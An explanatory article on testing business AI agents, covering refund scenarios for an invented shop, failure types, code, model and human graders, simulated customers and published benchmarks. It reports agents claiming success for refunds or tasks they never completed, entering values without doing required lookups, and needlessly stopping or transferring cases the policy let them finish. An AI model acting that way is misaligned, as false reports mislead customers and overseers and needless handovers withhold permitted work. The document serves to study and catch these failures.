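# Testing business AI agents: workflow scenarios, tool-call checks, policy grounding and handover to people

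## What a business agent does and how it fails

A business AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps on a company's behalf. Some agents answer customers by chat or telephone, while others work through tickets, forms and documents inside the company. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, both kinds have write access to business systems. They can issue a refund, cancel a booking or change an employee's record, so a mistake can cost money or expose private data even when the conversation was pleasant. Tests check whether the agent follows the company's rules and has done what it reports, before release and then on live cases.

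Companies already use such agents widely. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) gives live results for five of them, in logistics, debt management, credit management, card servicing and product education. The case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, include insurance claims, human-resources workflows and the internal operations of customer care. Of the agents in that study, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). Agents have become much more capable since then, so the typical limit is probably higher now.

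### An invented shop

An invented example makes the parts easier to follow. The shop agent handles refunds for an online shop that does not exist. Its policy text, meaning the written rules that the agent must follow and may quote, contains five rules:

- Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery.
- The agent may refund up to $100 without approval.
- The agent must check the customer's identity before giving any order detail.
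- Final-sale items are refundable only if faulty.
- The agent must transfer the case to a person if the customer reports an injury or fraud, makes a legal threat, or asks for a person a second time.

The agent has five tools. `verify_identity` compares the details a customer gives with those on the account, `get_order` fetches an order, `search_policy` finds passages in the policy text, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `transfer_to_human` passes the conversation to a member of staff.

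Suppose a customer of this invented shop writes that a kettle arrived last week, but she has changed her mind and wants a refund for order 4417. The software around the model gives it her message, the agent's instructions and a description of each tool. The model can respond with text for the customer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to a business system. A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, which are values such as an order number or a refund amount.

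The shop's rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity first, so it asks for her email address and postcode and sends both to `verify_identity`, which returns a match. It then calls `get_order` with the argument 4417 and gets back a record of one $64 kettle, delivered nine days ago and not a final-sale item. A call to `search_policy` returns the 30-day rule. Up to this point, the agent has only read data. It then calls `issue_refund` with order 4417 and the amount 64.00, which adds a refund record to the shop's database. Finally, the agent tells her that it has refunded $64 to her card because she asked within 30 days of delivery.

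That reply is a grounded answer, meaning that the text it relies on supports every factual claim in it. The amount comes from the order record and the time limit from the policy text. If she had added that the kettle's handle burned her, the agent should have passed the case to a person, which is called an escalation or handover.

### When nobody is on the other end

A back-office agent reads and writes in the same way, but it can start without a user typing anything. In Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an event in a connected system sends the agent a payload of instructions and information about the event, and the agent then chooses its actions. A Microsoft tutorial lists typical events, such as a new file, a new database record or a new form response. A timer can also start the agent every ten minutes.

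Other back-office agents work from tickets. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 420 tickets across seven business functions, from finance to legal affairs. One ticket asks the agent to find the head of the design department, find that person's main email account, and switch on an out-of-office message. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so if the agent picks the wrong person at the start, it switches on the message for a colleague's account, and every later call still runs without an error.

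The customer with the kettle will probably notice if her $64 never arrives. The colleague with the unwanted out-of-office message didn't ask for anything, so has no reason to check. When a timer starts the agent, there may be nobody waiting for a result. The same mistake can then repeat for weeks, so testing before release matters more for these agents than for those that talk to customers.

### The vocabulary of a test

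The usual terms come from Anthropic's January 2026 engineering post, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For a business agent, a task is a scenario with a starting state of the records, a customer's or clerk's goal, and conditions for passing. A trial is one run of the agent on one scenario. Since model outputs vary from run to run, each scenario needs several trials. The strict measure is pass^k, the probability that the agent passes all k trials.

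The transcript is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome, or end state, is what the business records contain when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passed, and one scenario can have several graders.

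A trial always tests the model and its surrounding software together. Liu and colleagues ran ten models inside five software frameworks. For the same model and tool interface, the median gap between the best and worst frameworks was 8.6 percentage points, so a company cannot infer its agent's reliability from a published score for the underlying model.

### Six kinds of failure

The table sets out six failures, with examples from the invented shop, and the layer of tests meant to catch each.

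| Failure | In the invented shop | Test layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong procedure | The agent reads out order details, then checks identity | Checks on which tools the agent called and when, in scenarios drawn from the policy |
| Wrong argument | The agent refunds $46 for a $64 kettle | Checks on the arguments of each tool call |
| Wrong record | The customer bought two kettles, and the agent refunds the other order | Comparison of the end state with the expected records |
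| Unsupported answer | The agent promises store credit for final-sale items, which no rule offers | Tests of whether the policy text supports the answer |
| Missed escalation | The customer mentions a burn, and the agent refunds her and closes the case | Handover scenarios before release, tracking of real cases after it |
| False success | The agent reports a refund that the records do not contain | Comparison of the agent's claims with the records |

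The kinds of failure overlap. For example, an agent usually reaches the wrong record by passing a wrong argument to a tool. The layers of testing overlap too, but to measure how much of what one layer misses is caught by another, a team has to plant faults and record which tests catch them.

Published counts disagree about which failure is the most common. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), missed required actions made up 70.3% of one agent design's failures and wrong arguments 20.4%. Liu and colleagues examined the 101 failed tickets of their best-ranked agent and found nearly the reverse. In 60% of the database-side failures, the agent wrote to the wrong record or filled in the wrong value, and in 28% it never made the required write. The mix also varies between lines of business, even for a single agent. In *LedgerAgent*, missed actions account for 98.7% of the telecom failures but 47.7% of the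 airline ones. A team would therefore be unwise to divide its tests among failure types based on someone else's breakdown.

Many of the missed actions reported in *LedgerAgent* were cases where the agent did the lookups, met an awkward detail such as a limit on payment methods, and then stopped or transferred the customer to a person, although the policy allowed it to continue. Some of these also count as unnecessary escalations, meaning cases passed to a person that the agent should have finished. A missed escalation is the opposite error, where the agent keeps a case that should have gone to a person. Even a correct transfer can come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human intervention preserved service quality when the issue was beyond the AI's capability, but helped less once customers had expressed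 frustration.

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe four kinds of procedural failure in 35 agents running on the platform of their employer, the vendor Yellow.ai: the agent skips a required tool call, breaks an explicit rule, takes steps out of order, or jumps to the last step. One agent asked for a cancellation reason before checking whether the customer could cancel. *FAMA* (2026) adds more specific causes that are useful when reading transcripts, including tool-call arguments that neither the user nor any tool supplied, data attached to the wrong entity, and an action that the customer confirmed but the agent never carried out.

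That last cause easily leads to false success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 1,730 failed runs by eight model families and sorted them by the wording of the closing message, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample. False success made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom support. Advani suggests that the telecom share may be lower because the simulated customer, played by a language model, could check the state independently. This is only a hypothesis, because telecom was the sole domain of that type and produced just 15 cases. If it holds, back-office agents are at greater risk of false success, because often nobody checks their work.

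The rate at which agents misreport what they did can be much higher under stress. In one condition of *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had complete documentation but out-of-date experience of how to use a tool, and 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a reply saying the task was done. The rate can also look much lower. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran 3,300 simulated phone calls to a bank's card line and found at least 27 explicit mismatches between what the agent said and what it did among 1,290 failed checks. The count was deliberately conservative, including only cases where the grader's written explanation named the mismatch.

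### Why the reply is not enough

In the invented shop example, the agent ends by telling the customer that it has refunded $64 to their card. It could send the same message even if it had never called `issue_refund`, had refunded the wrong order, had given out order details before checking identity, or had ignored two requests for a person. Someone who reads only the reply cannot tell these trials from the correct one. A reader can spot an unsupported answer in the reply, but only with the policy text at hand.

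*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured how often an agent's messages look right when its run has failed. It tested sixteen agents on 555 customer-management tasks. For 402 of the tasks, an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) assessed the agent's visible messages against written criteria without seeing any tool calls or records. On those tasks 1,490 runs failed overall, and in 650 of them (44%) the messages had passed. Of the 650, 508 lacked a required operation or made it too few times, 399 had faulty arguments and 141 had steps in the wrong order; many had more than one of these faults. Most of the other failed runs did show a fault in the messages. However, the judge had a list of what each correct reply must contain, so a manager skimming chats without one might catch fewer faults.

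An agent can fail even when its tool calls look right. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and the duplicate showed up only in the loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155. Liu and colleagues report a smaller error, made when an employee asked an agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent found the right account, called the right tool and quoted the updated record as evidence, but it had sent the word "False" as text where the system needed a true-or-false value. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on.

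Grading only the end state misses procedural errors. The bank in Meyer and colleagues' test requires the agent to offer a card freeze before replacing a lost or stolen card. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents passed 1 in 33 calls. Agents also leaked information in ways that leave no trace in any record. When callers probed to learn which of their identity details was wrong, agents passed 13 in 33 calls.

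In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for the same problem in τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail service tasks. Depending on the model and domain, 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained violations. An LLM judge identified the violations, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The paper's scheme usefully separates whether the agent followed the policy from whether it described the policy correctly to the customer, since an agent can do one without the other.

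### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic divides graders into three kinds. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, and they suit anything with a definite right answer: whether a refund exists, whether it is at most $100, whether the agent called the identity check. For example, the task-completion check in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, computes a digital fingerprint of the final database and of the expected one. It passes the trial only if the two match, so the same conversation always gets the same verdict. But code graders are brittle. In one research benchmark Anthropic describes, a grader set to accept 96.124991… rejected 96.12. After fixes to this and other faults in the test, and a move to a less restrictive software setup, one model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

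Model graders, or LLM judges, assess what code cannot check, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or whether a free-form answer stays within the policy text. They cost more than code, their verdicts can vary, and they must be calibrated against human judgement. They are also a poor choice for checking whether an action took place. Advani gave five judge models the transcripts of true and false successes, under several prompts, and the best combination scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Confident closing language misled the judges. Banerjee and colleagues guard against this by using code to check everything that leaves structured evidence. They give the judge only the content of the replies, and its verdict cannot override the code's result.

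Human graders, ideally people who know the business, set the standard for the other two. They can decide whether a borderline refund was fair or whether a distressed customer should have reached a person sooner. They are also slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends using them sparingly, mainly to validate the automatic graders. In 2025, however, 74% of agents in the production study that *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* summarises depended primarily on human evaluation.

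## Writing test scenarios from real workflows and policies

Teams can get scenarios from past cases and the written policy. Past cases show what customers and clerks ask for, while the policy covers situations that are rare or haven't come up yet.

### Collecting and ranking cases

Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks they already run by hand before each release. Once an agent is live, teams can find more in the bug tracker and support queue. A company without a live agent can use old tickets and complaints that its staff handled. To turn a ticket into a scenario, someone removes the personal data, rebuilds the records as they stood when the ticket arrived, and writes down the right result, which may differ from what the staff did.

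The team will have more tickets than time, so it ranks them by how often the situation occurs and how much harm a mistake would do. In the invented shop, customers might ask about delivery dates 400 times a month, and a wrong answer leads to a second message. Someone might try to get a refund through another customer's account only twice a month, but one mistake exposes private data. Multiplying frequency by harm gives a workable order. The team should include rare but severe cases whatever their rank, because nobody can estimate their frequency well.

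Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Suppose new instructions raise the pass rate from 50% to 80% on 30 scenarios. The standard error of that difference is about 12 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. To detect a later improvement from 90% to 93%, a team would need roughly 700 scenarios per version, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same scenarios.

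The people who build the agent shouldn't be the only ones writing its test scenarios. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build customer-service agents from a business's records, then tested those agents on hidden scenarios. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's coding tool, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for an expert-written reference. One cause was that the builders checked their work with tests they had written themselves, which missed what the builders had missed. A human team that misreads a rule can easily build the same mistake into both the agent and the test.

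### Splitting the policy into single rules

A policy sentence often contains several rules. The invented shop's five sentences contain eight, because the last one lists four reasons for a transfer: injury, fraud, a legal threat, and a second request for a person. Each needs its own scenario, since an agent can get three right and miss the fourth.

Shi and colleagues split policies in this way, into statements that a person can check independently, and verified by hand that the statements together covered the original. They then scattered the statements across handbooks, support transcripts, spreadsheets and emails. In some tasks they gave a few only to a simulated client, because real businesses also leave some of their rules unwritten. A team should therefore interview experienced staff as well as read the handbook.

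Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, record each rule on a "rule card" that links it to the evidence a grader should look for. A card for the invented shop's identity rule could contain:

- Source: the third rule of the refund policy.
- When it applies: the customer asks about an order or wants a refund.
- Required behaviour: the agent checks identity before giving any order detail.
- Evidence: a matching result from `verify_identity`, and the first message with an order detail.
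- Criterion: the matching result comes first.

Yu and colleagues derived 53 cards from regulations and used them to write 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and healthcare. Across seven models, 69% of runs reached the right end state, but 80% of those runs failed the process checks. The card reviewers were software engineers, and Yu and colleagues do not treat a failed check as a breach of the law. Even so, pass conditions should cover the process as well as the end state.

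### Start state, goal and pass conditions

A back-office case shows the parts of a scenario clearly because there is no conversation. The invented shop might also have an agent that approves supplier invoices. It may schedule payment only if the invoice matches both the purchase order and the delivery record. Otherwise it must put the invoice on hold and add a note to a clerk's queue.

In the start state, the shop has ordered 40 chairs at $50 each, the warehouse has recorded 36, and an invoice for $2,000 has arrived. The agent's goal is to process the invoice. To pass, it must leave the invoice on hold, schedule no payment, and add one note to the queue that mentions the four missing chairs. It must also read the delivery record before deciding, and leave every other invoice alone.

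*BizAgentBench* (2026) similarly divides its pass conditions into goal, process and protection checks. Claude Opus 5 passed all three in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Every model passed the process checks less often than the protection checks.

A customer scenario also has to specify what the customer knows and what she does if the agent refuses. Writers often forget the second part. Sierra, the company that develops τ-bench, lists missing fallback behaviour among the faults behind more than 75 task fixes in its *tau2 bench* repository. Software can catch some missing facts. For example, Yu and colleagues automatically reject a task if the customer must confirm a transaction number that isn't among her facts.

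A scenario should pass two checks that Anthropic recommends before it enters the suite. First, two experts in the business, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passes. If they disagree, the agent's score on that scenario partly depends on whose reading the grader follows, and the team can't tell an improvement from noise. Second, the scenario should have a reference solution, a known correct run that passes every grader. For the chairs, a developer writes out the right tool calls by hand, executes them on the start state and runs the graders. If the run passes, the scenario is solvable and the graders accept a correct answer.

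Running an agent that does nothing can also reveal weak pass conditions. In many refusal scenarios the records should not change, so an agent that never replies would pass a check on the records alone. The pass conditions for a refusal should therefore require the agent to give the customer an explanation.

### Choosing cases for the refund rule

Mistakes cluster at the edges of a rule, so the refund scenarios for the invented shop should cover both sides of each limit. The delivery was 30 or 31 days ago, the amount is $100.00 or $100.01, the item is ordinary, faulty final-sale or intact final-sale, and the customer has or hasn't proved her identity. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Testing each one with each of the four reasons for a transfer, and once with none, makes 24 × 5 = 120 scenarios.

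We learn little from most of the 24 cases. In 12 of them the customer hasn't proved her identity, so the agent should stop before applying the other rules. In the other 12, the agent should refuse a refund in eight, seek approval in two because of the amount, and issue the refund itself in only two.

It is better to start from a case that should succeed and change one condition at a time. If a case breaks two rules, an agent that knows only one of them will still refuse, and the test won't reveal that it doesn't know the other. A common shortcut in software testing, picking a small set in which every pair of values occurs at least once, works less well here. Six cases would be enough, but three of them would have no proof of identity and so would never reach the refund rules.

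| Days since delivery | Amount | Item | Identity | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $100.00 | Ordinary | Proved | Refund |
| 31 | $100.00 | Ordinary | Proved | Refusal |
| 30 | $100.01 | Ordinary | Proved | No refund without approval |
| 30 | $100.00 | Final-sale, faulty | Proved | Refund |
| 30 | $100.00 | Final-sale, intact | Proved | Refusal |
| 30 | $100.00 | Ordinary | Not proved | No order details, no refund |
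| 31 | $100.00 | Final-sale, faulty | Proved | Refusal |
| 30 | $100.01 | Final-sale, faulty | Proved | No refund without approval |

The last two rows test whether the agent wrongly treats a fault as an exception to the other limits.

This set is still one-sided, because an agent that refuses every refund would avoid paying out wrongly in all eight cases. Anthropic had the same problem when testing web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory. The shop's suite needs more ordinary refunds, such as the $64 kettle on day nine, and past tickets are a good source. Handover scenarios need a similar balance.

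The wording of a request can also affect an agent's accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rerun tasks with reworded requests and compare the accuracy. On Princeton University's public leaderboard for airline service tasks, 13 agents kept between 74% and 100% of their accuracy after rewording. Testing two or three phrasings of the most important scenarios takes little extra work.

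### Procedures as graphs

Longer procedures are easier to cover if the team draws them as a graph, with a point for each step and arrows labelled with the conditions for moving on. In the invented shop, the agent checks identity, then the delivery date, the type of item and the amount. This graph has seven routes. Three end early, because of a failed identity check, lateness or an intact final-sale item. The other four combine either an ordinary item or a faulty final-sale item with an amount within or above the limit. The eight cases in the table cover all seven routes. Covering every route is a minimum, because cases on the same route can test different misunderstandings, as a late faulty item and a late ordinary one do.

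*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an industry-track paper at the EACL conference, presents JourneyBench, a benchmark that automates this approach. A language model drafted ten procedures as graphs, and five contact-centre workers judged the logic, coherence and difficulty of each. Only four graphs satisfied all five workers on every point, so a company that lets a model draft its graphs should expect to repair or discard many of them.

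The team took three of the approved graphs, for telecoms, online retail and loan applications. Software listed every route through these graphs and turned each route into a scenario where everything works. It then produced variants in which the customer can't supply a required detail or a tool returns an error, bringing the total to 703 scenarios. A run scores zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of correct arguments.

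Balaji and colleagues tested two agent designs. One had the whole procedure in its instructions, while the other received one step at a time from software that tracked its position in the graph. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Scenario | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| A detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 |

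GPT-4o is an old model, and current models would probably score higher. But a team that tested only scenarios where everything works would have judged the two designs equally good.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SOPBench*, generate scenarios from the conditions in each rule. They write each rule twice, in plain language for the agent and in code for the grader. *AgentOrca* (2025), the first version of the paper, describes the method in detail. A rule can have a single condition, several that must all hold, several where any one is enough, or a chain that the agent must check in order. For example, an applicant scheduling a driving test must be old enough and eligible, and the requested slot must be valid. Switching these conditions on and off produces test cases, and the code determines the correct outcome of each.

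A run passes only if the agent breaks no condition, the final database matches the one the code produces, and the agent makes every required check before acting. The last requirement rules out lucky guesses, such as scheduling a test for an eligible applicant without looking up her age.

The current version of SOPBench has over 900 cases in seven customer-service fields. Li and colleagues tested 18 models in 2025, and several otherwise powerful ones passed only 30–50%. A company can adopt the method at modest cost if its rules are precise enough to write as code. The main risk is that a mistake in coding a rule produces a wrong verdict in every scenario that uses it, so the company still needs the reference solutions and expert verdicts.

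### When the scenario is wrong

Even widely used suites contain many faulty scenarios. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, each with an answer key that specifies the expected changes to the database. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the version used for the main results on the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), keeps only 26 of them. The HAL team dropped tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests, or past dates that made the requested action impossible. In other tasks the key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight it was forbidden to cancel.

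*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the same 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the agents scored under 2% on the faulty tasks, so half of the suite measured almost nothing about them.

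To separate an agent's mistake from a bad scenario, Kirgis and colleagues ask these questions in order:

1. Did the grader mark the run as a failure?
2. Did the agent comply with the written policy?
3. Did it reasonably do what the customer asked?
4. Does the answer key conflict with the policy or the tool results, or does the request have several reasonable readings?

They blame the scenario only if every answer is yes. Two language models applied these questions and found 92% and 96% of the tasks that the human audit had flagged, but about a third of their flags were false alarms. Models are therefore useful for a first pass, with a person confirming each case. Human auditors also disagree with each other, and an earlier audit at Amazon, reported in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), agreed with this one on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

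Because the first question starts from failures, this procedure will never reveal a scenario that a bad agent can pass. *MENTOR* (2026) describes such a fault in *SOP-Bench* (2025), an unrelated benchmark of industrial procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, agents had to look up details such as insurance status and enter the results when registering a patient. They often ignored the lookups and entered incorrect values, but the scorer still accepted the runs. Someone should therefore also read a sample of successful transcripts.

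The easiest faulty scenario to spot is one that no agent ever passes. Anthropic says that when a frontier model has a 0% pass rate over many trials, the task is most often broken. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks, changed 28 of its tasks. In one of them, the instructions asked for one database language while the tests expected another. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often, which can happen when the grader penalises the correct answer.

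Anthropic gives an example of this from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In some of METR's tasks, agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader passed them only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. The invented shop could make the same mistake with a grader that accepts refunds below $100 instead of up to $100.

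Sometimes the agent finds an answer that the scenario's writer never considered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it used a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result than the answer key allowed. Anthropic regards this as a better solution for the user, but a real airline might not want its agent to offer it. If the company accepts the loophole, it should widen the pass conditions; otherwise it should close the loophole in the policy text, because an agent that obeys the written rules hasn't made a mistake.

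### When the policy is unclear

Writing scenarios often exposes gaps in the policy. In the invented shop, a refund over $100 needs approval, but no rule covers how the agent gets it, and a large refund isn't among the reasons for a transfer. The $100 limit could apply to each refund or to each order, so one expert might allow two $60 refunds on the same order while another forbids them. The 30 days could be counted to the day the customer writes or the day the agent pays. The policy is also unclear on whether the limit applies to faulty final-sale items, though the table above assumes it does.

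The person who owns the policy should decide these questions, change the text that the agent and the staff use, and only then approve the scenario. If the test writer picked an answer and put it in the grader, which the agent never sees, the agent would fail for lacking information it was never given. Until the text is changed, the team can keep the scenario out of the pass rate and instruct the agent to transfer such cases to a person.

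## Running scenarios with simulated customers and stand-in tools

In scenarios run before release, a language model plays the customer and stand-in tools return results for the agent's tool calls, because the agent can't be tested on real customers or the live payment system.

### The test loop

In the invented shop, one trial of the kettle scenario goes like this:

1. The test software resets the records, so that the database contains the customer and her unrefunded order 4417.
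2. It gives the simulated customer a private goal. She wants her money back because she has changed her mind. She knows her email address, postcode and order number. If the agent refuses, she asks why once and then gives up.
3. The simulated customer writes the first message.
4. The agent answers or calls a tool. A stand-in executes or imitates each tool call and returns a result, until the agent has a message for the customer.
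5. The simulated customer responds to what the agent actually wrote, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.
6. The trial stops when the simulated customer ends the conversation, the agent transfers the case, or the conversation reaches a set number of messages.
7. The graders check the transcript and the end state.

Without the reset, the second trial would begin with a kettle already refunded in the first, and a correct agent would fail. Meyer and colleagues give every simulated phone call its own copy of the bank's database, so calls can't affect each other. Their simulated callers can repeat a request or demand escalation after a wrong refusal. The caller also decides when the call ends, so an agent can't pass by stalling.

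The agent shouldn't see the simulated customer's goal, and the simulated customer shouldn't see the pass conditions or the agent's instructions. Few customers of the invented shop would know, for example, that asking for a person twice triggers a transfer.

### Replaying old conversations

Replaying a customer's messages from an old transcript costs less than simulating the customer, but it stops working as soon as the new agent writes something different. Suppose the old agent asked "Shall I refund your card?" and the customer wrote "Yes please". If the new agent also asks whether to cancel the rest of her order, it will take the recorded "Yes please" as approval for a cancellation she never wanted. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an old session doesn't contain the right user reply to a new agent's actions.

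Replay works better for back-office cases because the whole input often arrives at the start. The invented shop's invoice for 40 chairs is the same whatever the agent does next, so the team can restore the records as they stood that day and send the agent the same invoice. Replaying recorded tool results is riskier. If the old agent looked up the delivery by order number and the new one searches by supplier, the recording won't contain the result of that search, but a restored database can return it. If the agent can write to a clerk and wait for a reply, the team needs to simulate the clerk as well.

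A team can also combine recording and simulation. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the full state of a simulated conversation before each customer message. A model then picks a point where a different message would probably change what the agent does, and the test resumes from there with a new message. With twelve conversations per task, a mix of eight full runs and four of these branches found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for twelve full runs. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81. Branching is a good way to look for faults efficiently, but its results shouldn't count towards the pass rate because the branches are chosen to provoke failures.

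### τ-bench and τ²-bench

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, established this kind of test for customer-service agents. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to change it to a 1,000 ml one. If the exact bottle is unavailable, she'll accept a different material. The agent passes if the final database matches the single correct end state and its messages contain the required information, which software checks by searching for set strings of text. The grader ignores how the agent got there.

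τ²-bench, from Barres and colleagues in 2025, gives the simulated customer tools too. A telecom customer may have to change a setting on her own phone while the agent talks her through it. The agent then has to give clear instructions and find out whether she followed them. According to Meyer and colleagues, τ²-bench also has separate checks on the state, the actions and the communication.

Scores on τ²-bench are now high. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a page that tracks published results, lists the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B at 84.4% in retail, 81.5% in airline and 97.8% in telecom, over four trials with GPT-5.2 as the customer. Those results date from February 2026, and the best current models probably do better, so the telecom tasks now do little to tell strong models apart.

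Scores in such rankings are comparable only if the benchmark version, domains and simulated customer are the same. LLM Reference ranks Qwen's three-domain average of 87.9% just below another entry's 88.1%, but the 88.1% covers only telecom, where Qwen scored 97.8%. Another tracker, Steel.dev's *tau bench*, gives the same Qwen model 68.4% and doesn't list test settings that could explain the gap.

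Test cases can also leak into the agent. Princeton removed one agent's results from its public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the examples supplied to that agent included cases from the test set. A company makes the same mistake if it pastes failed scenarios into the agent's instructions as examples and then tests the agent on those scenarios again. It should set aside some scenarios that nobody uses to improve the agent.

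### A test database or invented responses

Stand-in tools can use a test database that resets before each trial, as in τ-bench, or a language model can invent a plausible result for each tool call. The choice determines which faults a test can reveal.

| | Test database | Invented responses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a scenario | Someone writes consistent customer, order and payment records | A model fills in details from the tool descriptions |
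| Second refund on one order | Leaves a second record | Shows up only if the model keeps track of the first |
| Checking the end state | Code compares the records | No full set of records exists |
| Faults in back-end code | Show up if the test system runs the real code | Stay hidden |
| Slow responses and timeouts | Stay hidden unless the team adds them | Stay hidden unless the team adds them |
| Side effects, such as emails and card payments | Stay hidden unless the team connects test versions of those services | Stay hidden |

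Two failures from earlier sections show the difference. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, a doubled checkout showed up only in the loyalty balance, so a model inventing the results would have revealed it only by tracking the points. In Liu and colleagues' case, the software treated the text "False" as true and left an auto-reply on, but an invented response would probably have confirmed that it was off.

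Inventing tool responses takes much less preparation than building a database, where the tools, policy, records and customer's story all have to agree. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses a commercial simulator called Snowglobe. Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools and works out how the tools relate to each other. Each simulated customer gets some account data, and the model playing the customer also uses that data to answer the agent's tool calls. The model has to keep its answers consistent, so an order the agent looks up twice shouldn't change unless something has happened to it in between.

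In this design, one model supplies both the customer's story and the records, so the two may agree too well. Real customers misremember order numbers and delivery dates. Meyer and colleagues note that a lookup in a seeded database can contradict the customer.

Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not test back-end behaviour, latency, persistent state or side effects. A team can sensibly use invented responses to try out many versions, then run the scenarios that move money or change records on a test database. It should also deliberately make some tools time out or return errors. In the invented shop, `issue_refund` could pay the money and then time out, to test whether the agent checks the order before trying again.

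### The Nubank study

Nubank uses simulation to decide which versions of an agent to test on real customers. Alcobaça and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Run the current agent through the simulator and keep the transcripts as a baseline.
2. For each proposed change, write down what it should improve and what result would justify a live test.
3. Run the changed agent with the same simulator settings.
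4. Grade both sets of transcripts with the same graders.
5. If the result meets the criterion, the new version may go to a live A/B test, in which some customers get the old agent and others the new one. Otherwise, revise the change and compare it with the same baseline.

The baseline changes only when a new version replaces the current agent. The screen is meant to catch large differences, and small ones are assessed in live tests.

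To see whether simulated results track real ones, the team used four released versions of its Card Delivery agent. For each version it took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. An LLM judge applied five pass/fail checks to both, such as whether the agent verified the customer's input. The team also built a simple simulator for comparison, with one model playing the customer and another inventing tool results. Average failure rates over the five checks were:

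| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe identified the best and worst versions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simple simulator's scores had a correlation of −0.09, and it rated the best version as the worst. A quick home-made simulator can therefore mislead a team badly, even if it uses a strong model.

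However, four versions are too few to establish that Snowglobe's scores are reliable. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, a positive correlation this strong would still occur about one time in eight. Versions 1 and 3 swapped places between the simulated and real rankings, and a random ordering of four versions would match the real ranking at least as well one time in six. Snowglobe also exaggerated the gap between the best and worst versions, which was 25 points in simulation and 14 in reality. A team could reasonably use it to reject a version that looks much worse, but not to predict how much a change will help.

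The simulated customers also wrote far more, typically 111 words over a conversation compared with 19 for real customers. Almost a quarter of real customers sent only one message. A quarter of simulated conversations stopped at a limit of eight messages, so the simulator couldn't match the length of the longest real ones. When seven experts looked at 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without their tool calls, they correctly classified 77 of the 100 as real or simulated.

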